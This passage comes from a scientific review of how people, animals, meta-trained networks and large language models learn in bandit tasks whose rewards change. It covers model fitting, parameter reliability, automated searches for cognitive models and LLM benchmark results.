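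Ikwunne and colleagues also doubt that fitting a single learning rate to a whole block of trials is the best way to understand how people adapt. If people used one surprise-based rule throughout Behrens and colleagues' experiment, the rate fitted to the volatile phase would still be higher, because reversals cause large surprises. A higher fitted rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people changed their learning rule between phases.

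### Noticing that the arms have swapped

All these accounts assume that the learner keeps an estimate of each arm's reward and varies how fast it updates that estimate. In a reversal task, a person may instead know that one arm is good and the other bad, and only have to work out which is currently good. Researchers call the identity of the good arm a hidden state because it determines the rewards but the learner can't see it.

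The ideal Bayesian learner from the earlier discussion of scores works this way. Its arms pay off with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and swap with probability 2% before each trial, and it needs only one number, the probability b that arm A is the better one. After a failure on A, it applies Bayes' rule and then allows for a swap:

b := 0.2b / (0.2b + 0.8(1 − b))

b := 0.98b + 0.02(1 − b)

After a reward on A, 0.2 and 0.8 swap places in the first line. Over three failures, the learner's belief b that A is the better option falls from 97% to 33%, and its expected reward from A, 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b), falls from 0.78 to 0.73, 0.59 and then 0.40. To make the same changes, a delta rule would need learning rates of 0.07, 0.19 and 0.33 after the three failures.

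The learner has no learning rate, and its swap probability stays at 2% throughout. But a researcher who fits a delta rule to its behavior will see the fitted learning rate rise after each reversal, and will probably find a higher average rate in phases with more reversals. This could produce the main result of Behrens and colleagues without anyone estimating volatility. Soltani and Koechlin lean towards this view, concluding that people and animals probably infer the current hidden state approximately, without inferring higher-level causes such as the level of volatility.

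When a learner adapts faster after a reversal, the evidence often fits two accounts, that it adjusted its learning rate or that it noticed the reversal. Bordeaux Neurocampus (2026) reports an experiment by Hadrien Plat and colleagues on rats that lacked the brain chemical noradrenaline in the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats did well while the rules were stable but struggled after a reversal. The researchers interpret this as a failure to adjust the learning rate, but rats that were bad at noticing reversals would also struggle.

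Researchers who favor hidden states often fit a hidden Markov model, which works like the learner above but can estimate the probabilities from a person's choices. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* uses one for a task with two colored boxes, where the hidden state is the box that currently has the better odds. Fang and Piray used one for a two-sided version of their task, in which 723 people guessed on which side of a beach a sea lion had left treasure. The sea lion sometimes switched sides, and waves sometimes moved the treasure. The resulting learning rates again clearly rose with volatility and fell with noise. This result is weaker evidence than the one from the bird task, because the rates come from a fitted model that already treats volatility and noise in opposite ways.

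A basic learning rule sometimes describes behavior better than the hidden-state account does. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, people learned how to get relief from lasting pain while the reliability of the cues changed. The basic rule best described an estimated 62% of them, and the hidden Markov model 19%. A rule with a changing learning rate did no better than the hidden Markov model.

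A learner can also combine the two ideas by tracking the hidden state and learning how often it changes. The learner above abandons A after three failures in a row, but with a swap probability of 10% it would do so after two. An experimenter could let people settle on an arm, then give them the same few failures, once after a quiet phase and once after a phase with many swaps. Someone who assumes a fixed swap probability should leave the arm equally soon both times, while someone who has learned about the volatility should leave sooner after the phase with many swaps. The third casino experiment comes close to this test, and the difference that remained between the casinos counts against the idea that people assume a single fixed swap probability. But people might have remembered that failures meant more in the volatile casino, rather than how often its machines swapped.

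## Working out the learning rule from the choices

Researchers cannot observe a learning rate directly, so they estimate it from choices. Behrens and colleagues, for example, used each person's choices and outcomes to find the delta-rule learning rate that made those choices most probable. The same choices might have had a different explanation under another rule. To identify the rule itself, researchers therefore fit several candidate rules to the trial-by-trial choices and compare how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting. They then simulate choices from the best candidate and check whether these resemble the choices of real participants.

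### Fitting a rule to choices

A candidate rule assigns a probability to each choice, given the choices and rewards before it. If a rule gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 to the three choices a mouse made, the probability of the whole sequence, called the likelihood, is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43. Fitting the rule means adjusting the learning rate a and the inverse temperature β until the likelihood is as large as possible.

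The search can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so researchers usually start it several times from random points. Zhu and colleagues built the package rlfit to avoid getting stuck. In the basic rule they fit, a reward loses the same share of its influence on every trial. The package first drops this condition and requires only that rewards never gain influence as they age, which leaves a problem where the search can't get stuck. It then picks the learning rate that comes closest to the solution. On simulated two-armed bandits, this recovered the true choice probabilities about as well as repeated searching did, in less time. A slower method based on random sampling was slightly more accurate.

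A good fit can still leave the parameters uncertain. Suppose two agents start with an estimate of 0 for both arms and follow the delta rule with softmax. One has a = 0.25 and β = 8, the other a = 0.5 and β = 4. Both pull arm A and get a reward of 1. Their estimates for A are now 0.25 and 0.5, but softmax uses β times the estimate, which is 2 in both cases, so both agents repeat the choice with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88. They come apart only after further outcomes:

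| Outcomes on arm A | Chance of choosing A again, a = 0.25 and β = 8 | Chance of choosing A again, a = 0.5 and β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two wins | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A win, then a failure | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| A long run of wins, then three failures | 0.97 | 0.62 |

In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the latest reward has a weight of aβ, where a is the learning rate and β is the inverse temperature. A reward from i trials earlier has a weight of aβ(1 − a)^i. The two parameters can therefore be told apart only by how fast the weight of old rewards fades.

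Reversals are useful because they make informative runs of failures much more common. Suppose the agent with a = 0.25 makes the choices, and a researcher wants enough evidence to make the correct setting 20 times as probable as the other. This takes about 700 choices made after two wins, but only about nine made after a long run of wins followed by three failures. If the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the reward rates never change, the probability that three given pulls of it all fail is 0.8%. Just after a reversal that lowers its reward rate to 20%, that probability is 51%.

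Even so, a short session contains few of these informative choices. In Zhu and colleagues' mouse data, the fit improved little when the rule used more than the last five trials, so older rewards provide almost no information about the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also fitted versions with separate parameters for each spout and with a tendency to repeat choices. They scored each version on the same choices they had fitted it to, so the scores can be used to compare fitting methods but not to determine which rule the mice used.

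### Gains, losses and the arm not chosen

One common extension of the delta rule has a separate learning rate for each kind of outcome:

Q := Q + a_gain(r − Q) after a gain

Q := Q + a_loss(r − Q) after a loss

With rewards of 1 and 0, the estimate for an arm rewarded with probability p settles around p·a_gain/(p·a_gain + (1 − p)·a_loss). If a_gain is 0.7 and a_loss is 0.25, the estimate is about 0.92 for an arm rewarded 80% of the time and about 0.41 for one rewarded 20% of the time. This agent overestimates both arms and is slow to abandon an arm whose reward probability has dropped.

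The other extension concerns the arm the agent did not choose. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, used a two-armed task in which each choice won or lost a dollar, so r was 1 or −1. In this version, the agent treats the other arm as if it had given the opposite result:

Q_other := Q_other + κa(−r − Q_other)

The parameter κ ranges from 0, where the agent learns nothing about the other arm, to 1, where it learns as much about that arm as about the chosen one. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, with a = 0.3 and κ = 0.5. A loss on A lowers its estimate to 0.12 and raises B's to −0.19. The gap between the estimates shrinks from 1 to 0.31, compared with 0.52 if κ were 0, so the agent will switch sooner.

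Richer rules nearly always fit better, because they can imitate the simpler ones. Researchers correct for this with a penalty, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower is better.

Schaaf and colleagues fitted six rules to the reversal choices of 47 people, who did the task twice, five weeks apart. Rules with separate rates for gains and losses generally did better than those with one rate. It was unclear whether updating the unchosen arm also helped. With ordinary likelihood fitting, adding this update (with κ free) improved the total BIC by 291 points in the first session and worsened it by 9 in the second. When they fitted everyone together, using the group to steady each person's estimates, the rule with the update did better on a related score in both sessions. With a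 third method, which used prior expectations about the parameters, the rule without it did better in both.

The asymmetry between gains and losses also has more than one explanation. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, tested 150 people on a task with nine reversals. Their best rule updates both arms with a single learning rate but gives wins and losses different sizes. In the first session, a win pulled the average person's estimate towards 2.05 and a loss pulled it towards −0.70, at the same speed. Schaaf and colleagues would say that someone who reacts little to losses learns slowly from them. Under Williams and colleagues' rule, that person learns from losses as fast as from wins but minds them less.

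### A learning-rate difference that wasn't there

Differences in how people choose can also be mistaken for differences in how they learn. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 54 healthy people and 32 patients with major depression or generalized anxiety disorder. In a task like that of Behrens and colleagues, people could see what each of two shapes was worth but had to learn the odds. One shape's odds stayed at 75% for 90 trials. In another 90 trials, the odds were 80% and switched between the shapes every 20 trials. One run of the task offered points and the other threatened electric shocks.

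Earlier work had attributed the patients' poorer choices to learning rates that were lower or adjusted less to volatility. Fang and colleagues instead proposed a single learning rate and a mixture of three strategies. A person might multiply each shape's estimated probability by the size of its outcome, consider only the size, or repeat whatever they had often chosen before. The researchers fitted eight rules from four families. The six-parameter mixture had the best BIC, and a version with separate parameters for each condition did best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters less.

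In the six-parameter rule, patients gave a weight of about 36% to the strategy based only on reward size, and healthy people about 14%. The two groups' learning rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The patients' choices leveled off well short of the true odds even when these stayed the same for a long time. The mixture reproduced this pattern, but a low learning rate can't, because a slow learner would eventually reach the true odds.

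Fang and colleagues then simulated people who differed only in their strategies, and analysed the data with the rule that allows a separate learning rate for each condition. The estimated learning rate was higher in the volatile phase (p = 0.003), although the simulated people had the same rate throughout. The increase also tended to be smaller in the simulated patients, as in the earlier studies.

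A researcher who had fitted only the learning-rate rule would have had no reason to doubt this result, but comparing it with other rules would have exposed the problem. Fang and colleagues generated data from each of the eight rules and fitted all eight to every data set. The rule that had produced the data always came out best. This check, called model recovery, covers only those eight rules, and people may follow none of them.

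The strategy account probably doesn't fully explain the effect of volatility either. In Piray and Daw's bird task, which measures the learning rate without a choice between options, the rate still rose with volatility. Fang and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind for separating the two accounts, and accept that both could contribute.

### Are the fitted numbers stable?

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, researchers check whether the method can recover it. They simulate people with known parameters, fit the rule to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. If the estimates are close, they can test real people twice to see whether the parameter is stable. Researchers can't learn much about someone's personality or illness from a learning rate that changes within a month.

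Schaaf and colleagues did both. The table gives correlations for the reversal task, using the method that fits all participants together. The first three rows come from the rule with separate learning rates for gains and losses, and the last row comes from an extension of that rule to the unchosen arm.

| Parameter | True and recovered values, simulated people | Two sessions, simulated people | Two sessions, real people |
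|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Learning rate for gains | 0.74 | 0.59 | about 0 |
| κ, the update of the unchosen arm | about 0 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

The task could not measure κ even in simulated people, so its instability in real people is uninformative. The instability of the learning rate for gains is more troubling, because the fitting recovered that rate tolerably well in simulations. One reason for it may be that a win on an arm someone already likes barely changes their next choice, as the example with 0.97 and 0.95 showed. A loss often makes people switch arms, so its effect is easier to see in their choices.

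With only 47 people, these correlations are rough. The true value behind the 0.56 could easily be 0.35 or 0.7. Simple counts of behavior had correlations about as high as the best parameters, with 0.63 for win-stay and 0.55 for lose-shift. The correlations for personality questionnaires were 0.68 to 0.93.

Schaaf and colleagues gave another 69 people a task with fixed odds, where the correlation was only 0.21 for the loss rate and 0.41 for the inverse temperature. This would be expected if reversals supply the informative choices, but the smaller number of choices could also explain it. People made just 20 choices for each pair of pictures, compared with 250 between the same two shapes in the reversal task.

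Other studies are more encouraging. Williams and colleagues retested their 150 participants after about 12 days and found good to excellent reliability for all parameters of their best rule when they used information about the whole group to fit each person, but poor reliability with plain likelihood fitting. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno, 2022) also reaches a favorable conclusion, although Schaaf and colleagues note that the reliability of its learning rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 depending on the fitting method. Some of the disagreement is over labels, since a reliability of 0.65 is "good" on the scale that Williams and colleagues use and "moderate" on the one that Schaaf and colleagues use.

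In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, where people played a learning game many times, reliability was again lower for gains than for losses, at 0.23 for the win rate and 0.53 for the loss rate. Rules based on hidden states also have low reliability. In *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, 49 people repeated a reversal task, and the reliabilities of the three parameters of a hidden Markov model were about 0, 0.24 and 0.48.

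Researchers can still compare conditions. If the fitting noise is the same in a stable and a volatile phase, it averages out over enough people. Claims about individuals, such as a diagnosis based on a learning rate, need much better measurement than most of these studies achieved.

### Searching for rules automatically

All these comparisons depend on someone having thought of the right rule, so several groups now have a computer propose the candidates. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model rewrites computer programs. Each program is a complete learning rule. The computer fits each program's parameters to the choices and scores it, and the language model then writes variations on the programs that scored well.

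The team applied the method to choices from three species in reward-learning tasks, including rats choosing between two drifting arms. For each species, the best programs predicted choices better than the leading hand-made rule. In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), Castro writes that data simulated with the programs reproduce the scientifically important features of the real behavior. The team picked its final programs mostly for accuracy, but simpler ones that predict a little less well are also available.

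*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a similar search, DisCo, on data from 386 people doing a reversal task. Each person made 90 choices among three options, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the others 20%. The best option changed every 15 trials. DisCo fits a program's parameters to the first 45 choices and scores it on the other 45. The final scores come from one-fifth of the participants, whose data the search never used.

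| Rule | BIC on held-out people |
|---|---|
| Separate learning rates for gains and losses | 76.06 |
| Search starting from random choice, average of five runs | 70.64 |
| Search starting from the gain-loss rule, average of five runs | 74.49 |

Starting from random choice, the best program was the plain delta rule with softmax. It beat the gain-loss rule by 5.4 BIC points, but 3.8 of those come from having one parameter fewer, if the BIC penalty counts the 45 scored choices. That penalty is questionable here, because the parameters were fixed before the scoring and an extra one could no longer help by fitting noise. The delta rule gave a person's actual choices an average probability of about 0.50, compared with about 0.49 for the gain-loss rule and 0.33 for guessing.

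The search started from the gain-loss rule. Its best program uses one learning rate for all outcomes and shrinks the estimates of unchosen options towards zero on every trial. The best run scored 70.27, which for a rule with three parameters means an average probability of about 0.52 per choice. A typical person's 45 choices are about 18 times as probable under this rule as under the gain-loss rule.

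Under the new rule, people who seem to ignore losses may simply have forgotten the alternatives. Kwon and colleagues predict from this rule that, after a reversal, people should take longer to find the new best option if they haven't chosen it for a long time. An agent with a growing bonus for neglected arms would tend to find such an option sooner. The paper doesn't test this prediction, but anyone with reversal data could.

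GeCCo, an older search method, also found a rule with one learning rate and forgetting, but in its rule the estimates of all options fade. Both searches used the same language model and the same starting rule, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent discoveries would be.

A search that selects programs only by their score will also select some that cheat. DisCo rejects programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict, or later ones, and merges parameters that do the same job. When Kwon and colleagues switched off both safeguards, three of five runs on the reversal data ended with BICs of 23, 30 and 56. To reach a BIC of 23, a program must assign an average probability of at least 0.77 to each choice people made, which is hard to believe for people tracking noisy rewards. One rejected program from another task raised the value of the option the person had picked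 before calculating how likely they were to pick it.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that searches guided by a language model inherit biases from the model's training data. The delta rule appears in many papers and textbooks, and DisCo's instructions also required programs to learn option values from experience. The delta rule's reappearance in a search that started from random choice is therefore little evidence that people use it. The alternative is to search for equations directly in the data, but according to the same paper, these methods can express fewer kinds of rule.

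*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents DataDIVER, which scores programs on simplicity as well as fit. Some of its programs' new predictions held up when the researchers checked them against existing data. This is a better test of the programs than a high score, because the search had not selected them for those predictions.

Researchers can also use neural networks, which can learn a rule without anyone writing down its form. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* describes a compromise in which researchers choose the overall structure of the rule and networks learn the functions inside it. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead used networks small enough for people to inspect. Networks with one to four units, each carrying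 one number from trial to trial, often predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than classical rules, and about as well as much larger networks.

With two arms and one unit, that number can represent how strongly the agent prefers arm A. A researcher can plot how much the preference changes after a win on A against its strength before the win, and draw similar plots for the other outcomes. The basic rule that Zhu and colleagues fit would give a straight line with a slope of −a. If the line bends, the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is, and no single value of a can describe it.

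## Networks trained to adapt within a task

Researchers can also train a network on thousands of bandit runs and let it develop its own learning rule. Such a network learns to earn rewards, unlike the networks at the end of the last section, which learned to predict someone else's choices.

### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in the activity

Two papers from 2016 introduced the method for bandits, one by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL^2*, the other by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its activity, from one trial to the next. Training goes as follows:

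1. Draw a new bandit task and reset the network's activity.
2. On each trial, give the network its last choice and last reward as input. It outputs a probability for each arm, and a random draw decides which arm it pulls.
3. Use the rewards from the run to change the network's weights slightly, so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.
4. Repeat with new tasks many thousands of times.
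5. Freeze the weights and test the network on tasks it has not seen.

Because the best arm differs from run to run, the weights can store a way of finding it but not which arm it is. During the test only the network's activity changes, so any improvement within a run must come from those changes. When Wang and colleagues left the reward out of the input, the network performed at chance.

Duan and colleagues trained networks on bandit tasks in which each arm had a fixed probability of reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 new tasks.

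| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did about as well as the best hand-designed rules in short runs but did worse in long ones. It could match the Gittins index because it had trained on runs of exactly the same length as the test, whereas the Gittins index is optimal for discounted reward in an endless run.

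### A network that adjusts to volatility

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on two arms with reward probabilities p and 1 − p, where p jumped often in some runs and rarely in others. The network was not told which kind of run it was in. With its weights frozen, it had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a delta rule with the best fixed learning rate, 0.5. These baselines were not strong, since UCB is designed for fixed reward probabilities and the Thompson sampler assumed a steady drift.

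A delta rule fitted to the network's choices had a higher learning rate in volatile runs. The same fit to choices made by a real delta rule showed no such difference, so the fitting method alone does not produce it. But an agent that only tracks which arm is currently good, with a fixed swap probability, could also produce the difference.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) studied the internal workings of such a network. They trained it on 40,000 runs of 200 trials, each of which switched between stable and volatile phases. In stable phases, one arm paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%. In volatile phases, one arm always paid off and the other never did, and the payoffs swapped with probability 20% before each trial. They then tested the network on a task based on Behrens and colleagues' experiment with people. The task had one block of 100 trials with payoff rates fixed at 75%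 and 25%, and another block of 100 trials with rates of 80% and 20% that swapped every 25 trials. The blocks could come in either order.

With its weights frozen, the network's fitted learning rate rose in the volatile phase, as it does in people. The activity of about 37% of the network's 48 units followed the volatility. When Wang and colleagues lowered the activity of the two units that followed it most closely, the fitted learning rate fell. This is better evidence than the fitted rates alone because it shows that a signal inside the network affects how fast it learns. The signal might have reflected the absence of noise instead of volatility, since the volatile phases in training were also free of noise, but Wang and colleagues got similar results when they trained on data that did not tie the two together.

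One theory treats such a network as a model of the brain, in which dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex and the activity of that region does the fast learning. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* supports this division between slow and fast learning with evidence from mice doing a reversal task. The mice needed changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex to improve from session to session, but expert mice did not need them to learn from trial to trial. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, rats learned that food at a location depletes and then recovers. As they learned this rule, the activity of their prefrontal cortex changed systematically, which altered how the region turned rewards into estimates.

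### What a transformer can represent

Most recent work uses transformers, the kind of network behind language models. On every trial, these transformers choose an arm by processing the record of past choices and rewards, called the context, instead of updating an internal state from trial to trial. To forget old trials, they have to give those entries no weight.

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can do this. They construct one that imitates MASTER, the algorithm that runs overlapping copies of a stationary algorithm and restarts after an alarm. It works in four stages:

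1. The input repeats the record once for each of MASTER's time scales (1, 2, 4 trials and so on), which makes 11 copies for a run of 1,000 trials.
2. Attention layers, which decide how much weight each entry gets, blank out random stretches of each copy. They take their randomness from the data, by ranking one input number among the others. On each trial they keep only the shortest copy that is still active. This does the forgetting.
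3. Further layers imitate a stationary algorithm, such as LinUCB, on what is left.
4. The network computes MASTER's two tests, and if one signals a change, a two-layer block sets the running totals to zero. This does the restarting.

The construction differs slightly from an ordinary transformer. Chen and colleagues sketch how an ordinary transformer could do the same but leave the full proof for later.

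The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the stationary algorithm produces optimistic reward estimates, as UCB does, and that these come close to the true rewards while the environment changes little. The second is that some transformer can imitate that algorithm as closely as desired. Earlier work proved the second assumption for LinUCB and Thompson sampling, but Chen and colleagues concede that it may look strong.

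The regret is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most

(cost of imperfect training) + εKT + min{√(JT), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T}

where ε is the largest allowed gap between the network's and the teacher's log-probabilities for any choice, K is the number of arms, J the number of stretches with constant odds and V the variation budget. The last part is the best possible growth. It dominates only if ε is at most 1/T³ and the number of training runs is at least of order T³ ln T. For runs of 200 trials, that is about 42 million runs, and the formula for the network's size gives layers about 12 billion units wide, in both cases before an unknown constant. Chen and colleagues reply that modern language models readily meet such conditions. No real network has layers anywhere near that wide, although a much smaller one might do in practice.

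The last part of the bound also comes from the published analysis of MASTER. Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in that analysis that invalidates the proof. Other bandit algorithms reach this growth rate, so a repaired version with a different teacher seems possible, but it would need a new construction.

### What training produces

Training may not find a suitable setting of the weights even if one exists. Chen and colleagues define the trained network as the one that best fits the teacher's choices, and assume that training reaches it. To get from their general bound to the optimal one, they also need the trained network to match the teacher closely on every possible record, but they rely on a theorem that shows only that some transformer does. Their proof therefore establishes what a transformer can represent, and is much weaker as a guarantee about training.

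In the hardest bandit task that Duan and colleagues tested in 2016, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, a network trained on rewards improved on random choice by only 88% as much as the Gittins index did. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better rule than the one it had learned from rewards.

Training from rewards can also fail. In the bandit experiments of *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks (2025)*, about half of the training runs never reached strong performance. The 2016 results of Wang and colleagues are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, chosen using separate test runs.

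Training a network to copy a teacher algorithm is more dependable, but the network also copies the teacher's weaknesses. In *Transformers as Decision Makers (2023)*, a transformer trained to act like Thompson sampling closely matched it on a task where UCB did better. For changing rewards, Chen and colleagues give regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, for a transformer that copies LinUCB, because LinUCB weights old observations as heavily as new ones.

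In a third method, the experimenter knows the correct arm and shows it to the network during training. A network trained this way in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making (2024)* beat the standard algorithms on a task with 20 arms and 100 trials. The paper attributes this partly to the network's greedier choices. Greedy choices work well in a short run with fixed odds, but they would probably hurt performance if a neglected arm could improve.

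Chen and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-2 transformer with 16 layers. It chose among ten arms with numerical features, and its regret was no higher than that of LinUCB, Thompson sampling or their MASTER versions. The first task ran for 1,000 trials. Rewards lay between 0 and 1, except in two stretches of about 50 trials, where they lay between 3 and 4. The description suggests that the increase applied equally to all arms. If so, the best arm never changed, and the task tested whether an agent keeps choosing well when rewards jump.

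In the second task, each reward was multiplied by cos(2πbt), where t is the trial number. Whenever the cosine turns negative, the best arm becomes the worst. The cosine averages zero over a full cycle, so an algorithm that averages all past rewards, such as plain LinUCB, ends up with nearly equal estimates for all arms and is easy to beat. The MASTER versions were hardly stronger because, as noted earlier, MASTER's tests don't trigger in runs this short. Chen and colleagues did not compare the transformer with a sliding window, discounting or a working change detector, so it isn't known whether it adapts better than a simple forgetting rule.

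### Expectations carried over from training

A network trained to maximize reward should come to act like an ideal learner for its training tasks, and it then responds to every test as if it were another of those tasks. Consider two arms that give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which swap from time to time. After a long run of rewards from one arm, the ideal learner described earlier switches after two failures in a row if swaps come every 10 trials on average, after three if they come every 50, and after five if they come every 1,000.

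A good arm fails twice in a row by chance about once every 30 trials, so a network that has learned the right rule for the fastest swaps would keep leaving it in a test where nothing changes. A network that has learned the right rule for the slowest swaps would need up to about ten trials to leave the bad arm after a real swap.

In Chen and colleagues' second task, the network trained on b = 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02, so the arms' ranking flipped every 100 to 25 trials. It did well at b = 0.018, within that range, but at b = 0.025, with a flip every 20 trials, it no longer beat algorithms that are poorly suited to the task. Chen and colleagues think the training data included too little fast change. It is also unclear how the network succeeded at b = 0.018. Every run started at the same point of the cosine, so the network could have learned when to expect the flips instead of reacting to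 them, and timing learned from slower cycles would fail on a faster one.

The same paper notes that its regret bound makes no assumption about how much the training tasks change. The bound can be reconciled with the failure at 0.025 because the proof assumes a close match with the teacher even on records that the training data never contained. Chen and colleagues leave open how the kind and amount of change in training affect the result.

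Networks also carry over expectations about how the arms are related. In 2016 Wang and colleagues trained networks on five kinds of two-armed task with fixed reward probabilities, and tested each network on all five. Networks trained on mirrored arms, where one arm's probability is 1 minus the other's, did worse on independent arms than the network trained on independent arms. That network did worse than them on mirrored arms, because it had not learned that pulling one arm gives information about the other. Networks trained on easy mirrored tasks did well on hard ones, but those trained on hard ones did poorly on the other tasks.

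Training tasks can even produce a preference for one particular arm. *Connect the Dots (2026)* proves this for a minimal case with two situations and two actions, where the better action pays 0.6 and the other pays 0.4. Training leads to a policy that responds to the situation if the two situations are about equally common, but to a fixed preference for one action if one situation is too common. Suppose action 1 is better in 90% of training cases. Always choosing it earns 0.58 on average, so responding to the situation could add at most 0.02. If action 2 is better in 90% of test cases, always choosing action 1 earns 0.42, less than the 0.50 from choosing at random.

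Networks tolerate some mismatches between training and testing better than others. The transformer in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2023)* stayed effective at noise levels absent from its training, though the arms' odds did not change. The obvious remedy for a mismatch in the rate of change is to train on a wide range of rates, so that the network has to infer the current rate from the rewards. Wang and colleagues' 2018 network was trained only on swaps with a 20% chance per trial or on no swaps, yet it raised its learning rate when the arms swapped every 25 trials.

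Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, criticise the field's usual tests, which measure performance on new tasks or improvement with a longer record, because an agent can pass both and still rely on outdated rewards after a change. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains language models on bandits and tests them in the usual way, shifting the average rewards, the noise, the type of reward and the number of arms, but not how often the odds change during a run. Run and Ding want researchers to report recovery after a change and to vary how often changes come. The 2016 grid of Wang and colleagues, which pairs every training task with every test task, would serve this purpose if its rows and columns were rates of change.

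## Large language models on changing bandits

A language model can play a bandit task without being trained on it. The experimenter describes the task in words, the model answers with the name of an arm, and a program draws the reward. Each choice is a separate call to the model. The prompt for trial 100 contains the instructions and a list of the 99 earlier choices with their outcomes, and the model has no other record of the run. Its weights don't change, so it can adapt only by using that list.

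Long runs are expensive when every trial needs its own call to the model. The reversal study by Wang and colleagues took 300,000 calls to run three models on two schedules, with 200 runs of 250 trials for each combination, and the prompts grew longer on every trial. Zhang and colleagues used only 15 runs per setting when they tested models on the four-armed random walk, so their averages are much less precise.

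Prompts also differ in how much they reveal about the changing rewards. Wang and colleagues tell the model that the better option may change several times, and the four-option prompt in *Cross-Centaur* includes a similar warning. Zhang and colleagues say only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time". They also tell the model that it is "a real human agent", so it might imitate a person even when another strategy would earn more.

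### Four drifting machines

Zhang and colleagues took their human data from an earlier drug experiment, in which 31 men each made 300 choices after taking a placebo. The men earned a bonus of €30 to €50, depending on their points. The researchers tested six language models in the spring and summer of 2025 and varied how much five of them reasoned before choosing. They told three either not to explain their answer or that they could "think out loud", and they changed a built-in reasoning setting for the other two. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, always reasons.

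Regret here is the highest payoff that any machine gave on a trial minus the payoff the agent received. An agent that always played the machine with the highest average would still have a little regret by chance. An agent choosing at random would have a total regret of about 4,800 points over 300 trials on a typical run of the original task.

| Agent | Regret with little or no reasoning | Regret with reasoning | Uncertainty bonus φ with reasoning |
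|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,599 | 2,473 | −10.5 |
| o3-mini | 3,064 | 1,804 | −4.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 3,686 | 1,504 | −2.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2,551 | 1,551 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,089 | 1,678 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1,532 | −2.5 |

People had a regret of 1,509, and UCB had 2,308. Reasoning lowered regret for every model tested both with and without it, and cut Gemini-2.0-Flash's by more than half. Zhang and colleagues write that people had the lowest regret, but in their figures Gemini-2.0-Flash with reasoning was five points lower. The standard errors are between about 125 and 250 for people and the best models, so people and at least three models are tied.

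UCB is a weak baseline for this task. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with versions of UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy that assume fixed rewards and give a payoff from 200 trials ago as much weight as the latest one. They did not include a delta rule, sliding window or Kalman filter, so the comparison can't show whether a reasoning model tracks changing rewards as well as a simple rule that gives recent payoffs more weight.

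### Do the models avoid uncertain machines?

The last column of the table comes from a choice rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted to every agent. A Kalman filter supplies an estimate Q and an uncertainty S for each machine, and softmax then works on

Q(k) + φS(k) + ρ (if machine k was the last choice)

A positive φ means the agent favors machines it is unsure about, which is directed exploration. People had a φ of 0.88 and a repeat bonus ρ of 5.45. All the language models had a negative φ, with or without reasoning. If a neglected machine has the same estimate as the current one but is 5 points more uncertain, the extra uncertainty adds 4.4 points to its value for people and subtracts 12.3 points for DeepSeek-R1.

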